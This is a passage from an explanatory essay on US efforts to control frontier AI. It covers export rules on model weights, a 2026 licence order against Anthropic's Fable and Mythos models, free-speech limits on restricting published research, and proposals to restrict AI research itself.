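A government can set secrecy rules for every company in its territory, whereas MIRI and Conjecture could set them only for their own staff. US officials have mostly used that power to control models and have not restricted published methods.

### The 2025 rule on weights

American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export certain goods, software and technical knowledge that could help foreign armies or weapons programmes. In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, BIS added AI weights to its control list for the first time. BIS explained in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance.

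The AI Diffusion rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, officials would presume that an application to export weights should be denied, but companies could send them to most users in 18 friendly countries and territories without applying.

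Open-weight models were exempt, and they could also raise the threshold for closed ones. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule did not cover closed models that took less computing to train than the most advanced open-weight model. If an open-weight model had been trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would not need a licence. This makes sense, since guarding a model's weights achieves little when people can download a better model. At the time, no open-weight model was close to the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

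The rule did not stop anyone from publishing methods. A company that couldn't send its weights to a customer in India could still post the architecture, hyperparameters and training procedure online, where the customer could read them.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier the Commerce Department, now under President Donald Trump, said it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. A year later it had not formally rescinded the rule, although many accounts say it did. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*). The law firm Pillsbury points out that the government has five years to pursue violations, so a company that ignores the rule takes some risk, though probably a small one under the current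 administration.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

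The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the method had exposed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. After two weeks Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. The company restored the models on 1 July.

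Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a company that it now needs a licence for something. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a provision that lets officials place interim controls on emerging technology. The order covered people from every foreign country, which is much broader than the military intelligence regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department had often sent such letters to block chip sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

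The order named two models and did not mention how to build them. It was doubtful whether the order could lawfully cover people who only used the models. Under the export rules, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. Someone who asks Fable a question sees the answer but not the weights, architecture or code. The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review argues in response that the rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can work backwards from the program to its source code.

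In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it. A control on the weights alone would have been easier to defend in court. But Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so, as Rozenshtein points out, that control would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff, perhaps including people needed to fix the problem.

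The government has since set up a "voluntary framework" for examining leading models before release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished it in August but had not published it by October. That month, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about the framework, including which models it covers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, such as China's Kimi K3 and Qwen.

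### Why published work is exempt

US export rules don't apply to most technology and software that someone has made freely available to the public. The regulation, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, lists libraries, open conferences and public websites among the ways to do this. It also lets researchers send manuscripts and algorithms to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers and conference organisers, provided they intend to publish. A companion rule, BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts unpublished research results if the researchers intend to publish them.

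Export law draws the line between published and unpublished material, so openly released weights are as exempt as a paper. The regulation still covers some encryption software, and computer files that are ready to make a gun on a 3D printer or milling machine, even when they are published. A gun file is fairly similar to the weights of a dangerous model, because its holder can skip most of the skilled work. Officials could write a similar exception for weights and leave papers exempt. But Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of weights by publishing them. The exception would therefore have to stop the release itself.

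These exemptions can discourage researchers from withholding hazardous work. A researcher who posts a new training method online is outside the export rules, but may come under them by deciding the method is too hazardous to publish and sending it privately to three trusted colleagues in other countries, because deciding to keep a result restricted ends the research exemption. Many unpublished results still need no licence, depending on their subject and destination. But the legally safest course is to publish everything, even though a safety researcher might want to withhold some results.

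### Source code as speech

Congress could remove these exemptions, but the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, would still make it hard to restrict papers.

The best-known test came in the 1990s, when export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. According to Lawfare, the State Department refused permission for both the source code and the academic paper. Bernstein sued, and a federal court ruled that both were speech. In 1999 an appeals court also sided with him on source code, which people can read, but did not extend its reasoning to object code, which only machines read. The case ended without a ruling that binds other courts.

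Mark and Scher (2025) apply this distinction to AI in *Governing AI R&D*. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them, discuss them and learn from them. Weights are more like object code, because they are instructions to a machine and nobody uses them to explain an idea to someone else. The comparison is imperfect, since interpretability researchers study weights to learn how a model works.

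Another article in Lawfare argues for more protection, on the grounds that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" given how developers make them and what they are made of. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question open but still recommends that any licensing system for weights include free-speech protections. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether software is speech.

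Courts have also let governments regulate code for what it does, even when the code is partly speech. In 2001 an appeals court upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI models could survive a similar court challenge. It would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not set such standards.

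A ban on publishing research would be much harder to defend, because it stops speech before anyone can hear it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test lawyers take from that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It almost certainly couldn't show this for a paper on cheaper training, since any harm would come later and depend on what other people did with the idea. Mark and Scher doubt that courts would let the government classify AI research. Their doubts are more convincing than an opponent's would be, because they would like the government to have that power and Scher works at MIRI.

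In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The Atomic Energy Act makes such information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. About six months later a newspaper printed a letter covering much of the same material, and the government dropped the case.

### Guarding a file and guarding an idea

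Officials can order a named company to secure its model weights and check that it complies. A method is harder to contain because anyone with the right training may come up with it independently. DeepSeek published its group-scoring algorithm before OpenAI announced o1, so a law against leaks could not have prevented its publication.

A ban that covered independent discovery, as the Atomic Energy Act does, would still apply only in countries that adopted it. Officials would also have to tell researchers what not to discover. They would reveal the method if they described it precisely, but a vague description would forbid a lot of harmless work. Prosecutors face a similar problem with leaks of classified information, which Mark and Scher note are often handled without a trial because evidence given in court could reveal more secrets.

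### Review by conferences and employers

Conferences and employers can restrict papers more easily than a government can, since they don't have to prove to a court that a paper would do harm. The two differ in when they see the work and what they can do about it.

| Type of review | Who judges | When | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI's recommendations | Researchers, their managers and conference reviewers | From the planning of a project to peer review | None, unless an organisation adopts them |
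| Conference ethics review | Ethics reviewers advise and the organisers decide | After the authors submit a finished paper | Ask for changes or reject the paper |
| Lab publication review | Managers and senior colleagues | Before the paper leaves the company | Delay or block the paper |

In 2021, Partnership on AI recommended that research managers look for harmful consequences early in a project, when changing course is still easy. It also asked them to commend researchers who identify them, because researchers who expect only trouble for raising a risk have a reason to keep quiet.

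Conference review comes much later. At NeurIPS, scientific reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, and the organisers can reject it. However, AI researchers often post their papers online before a conference decides on them, so a rejected paper may already be public. A rejection mainly denies the researchers prestige, which might affect what they study next. Many researchers would also not think to check whether a paper speeds up AI development, judging by the impact statements of 2020.

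A company has the most power because it can stop an employee's paper before anyone outside sees it. But it may use that power for purposes other than safety. Google DeepMind's publication rules, for instance, also protected it from competitors and criticism. Outsiders can't tell how many papers the company has blocked or why. MIRI and Conjecture restricted results for safety reasons, but their rules covered few people.

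Biologists have had a form of review that is more formal than a conference but less binding than a court. The US advisory board on the H5N1 papers could only make recommendations, but the journals took them seriously. AI research has no standing board of this kind. The closest equivalent is in cryptography, where the NSA has wanted to see significant findings first, though the agency also has its own uses for them.

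### Proposals to restrict the research itself

Some people think that rules on models are too weak and want to restrict research as well. The most detailed proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the 2025 export rule. GPT-3 would have been within that limit, but Llama 3.1 405B used almost 40 times as many operations as it allows. Countries would have to monitor any group of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify. The main reason, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that superhuman AI built anywhere with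 present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe.

Limits on computing lead to limits on research because each paper that makes training more efficient weakens the limit on chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in training, so 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. If someone published a method that needed a tenth of the computing, a hidden group with the same 16 chips could build an equally capable model in about six months. For supporters of the agreement, a paper on efficiency can therefore be more dangerous than the weights of any one existing model.

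Enforcement is the hardest part. Inspectors can trace chips because few factories make the advanced ones and large data centres use a lot of electricity. They would have much more trouble finding three people testing an idea on a small model. A country outside the agreement could also publish the forbidden results. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

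A research ban would also restrict useful science, because a cheaper training method helps universities and hospitals as well as anyone secretly building superintelligence. Officials would have to rule on hard cases such as Anthropic's induction-heads paper. They would probably get many of these wrong, and a cautious official would have more reason to forbid a paper than to allow it.

Whoever made those decisions would have a great deal of power, and the order against Anthropic gives some reason to worry about how officials would use it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting at the time, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of hostility, but a company in that position could reasonably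 suspect it. Supporters of an international agreement can answer that unrestricted development might give even more power to whichever company or country builds superintelligence first.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Newsweek reported that Sanders again urged a pause and a ban in early December.

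Other bills focus on developers and their models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give developers duties to assess and report risks, and those duties would depend on the developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. On 4 December 2026, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared a revised version of the act with two other proposals.

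| Proposal | What it would restrict | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's international agreement | Large training runs and some research | Draft by a nonprofit |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, its precursors and advanced development | Introduced, not law |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Not law |
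| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models without approval | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous models and possibly the speed of progress | Discussion draft |

The NSA reportedly secured a pause in AI code-breaking work by requesting it, without a new law. Only a few companies have models strong enough for that work, and its danger is easy to explain. A similar request about training methods would have to reach thousands of researchers in many countries, most of whom don't think their work is dangerous.
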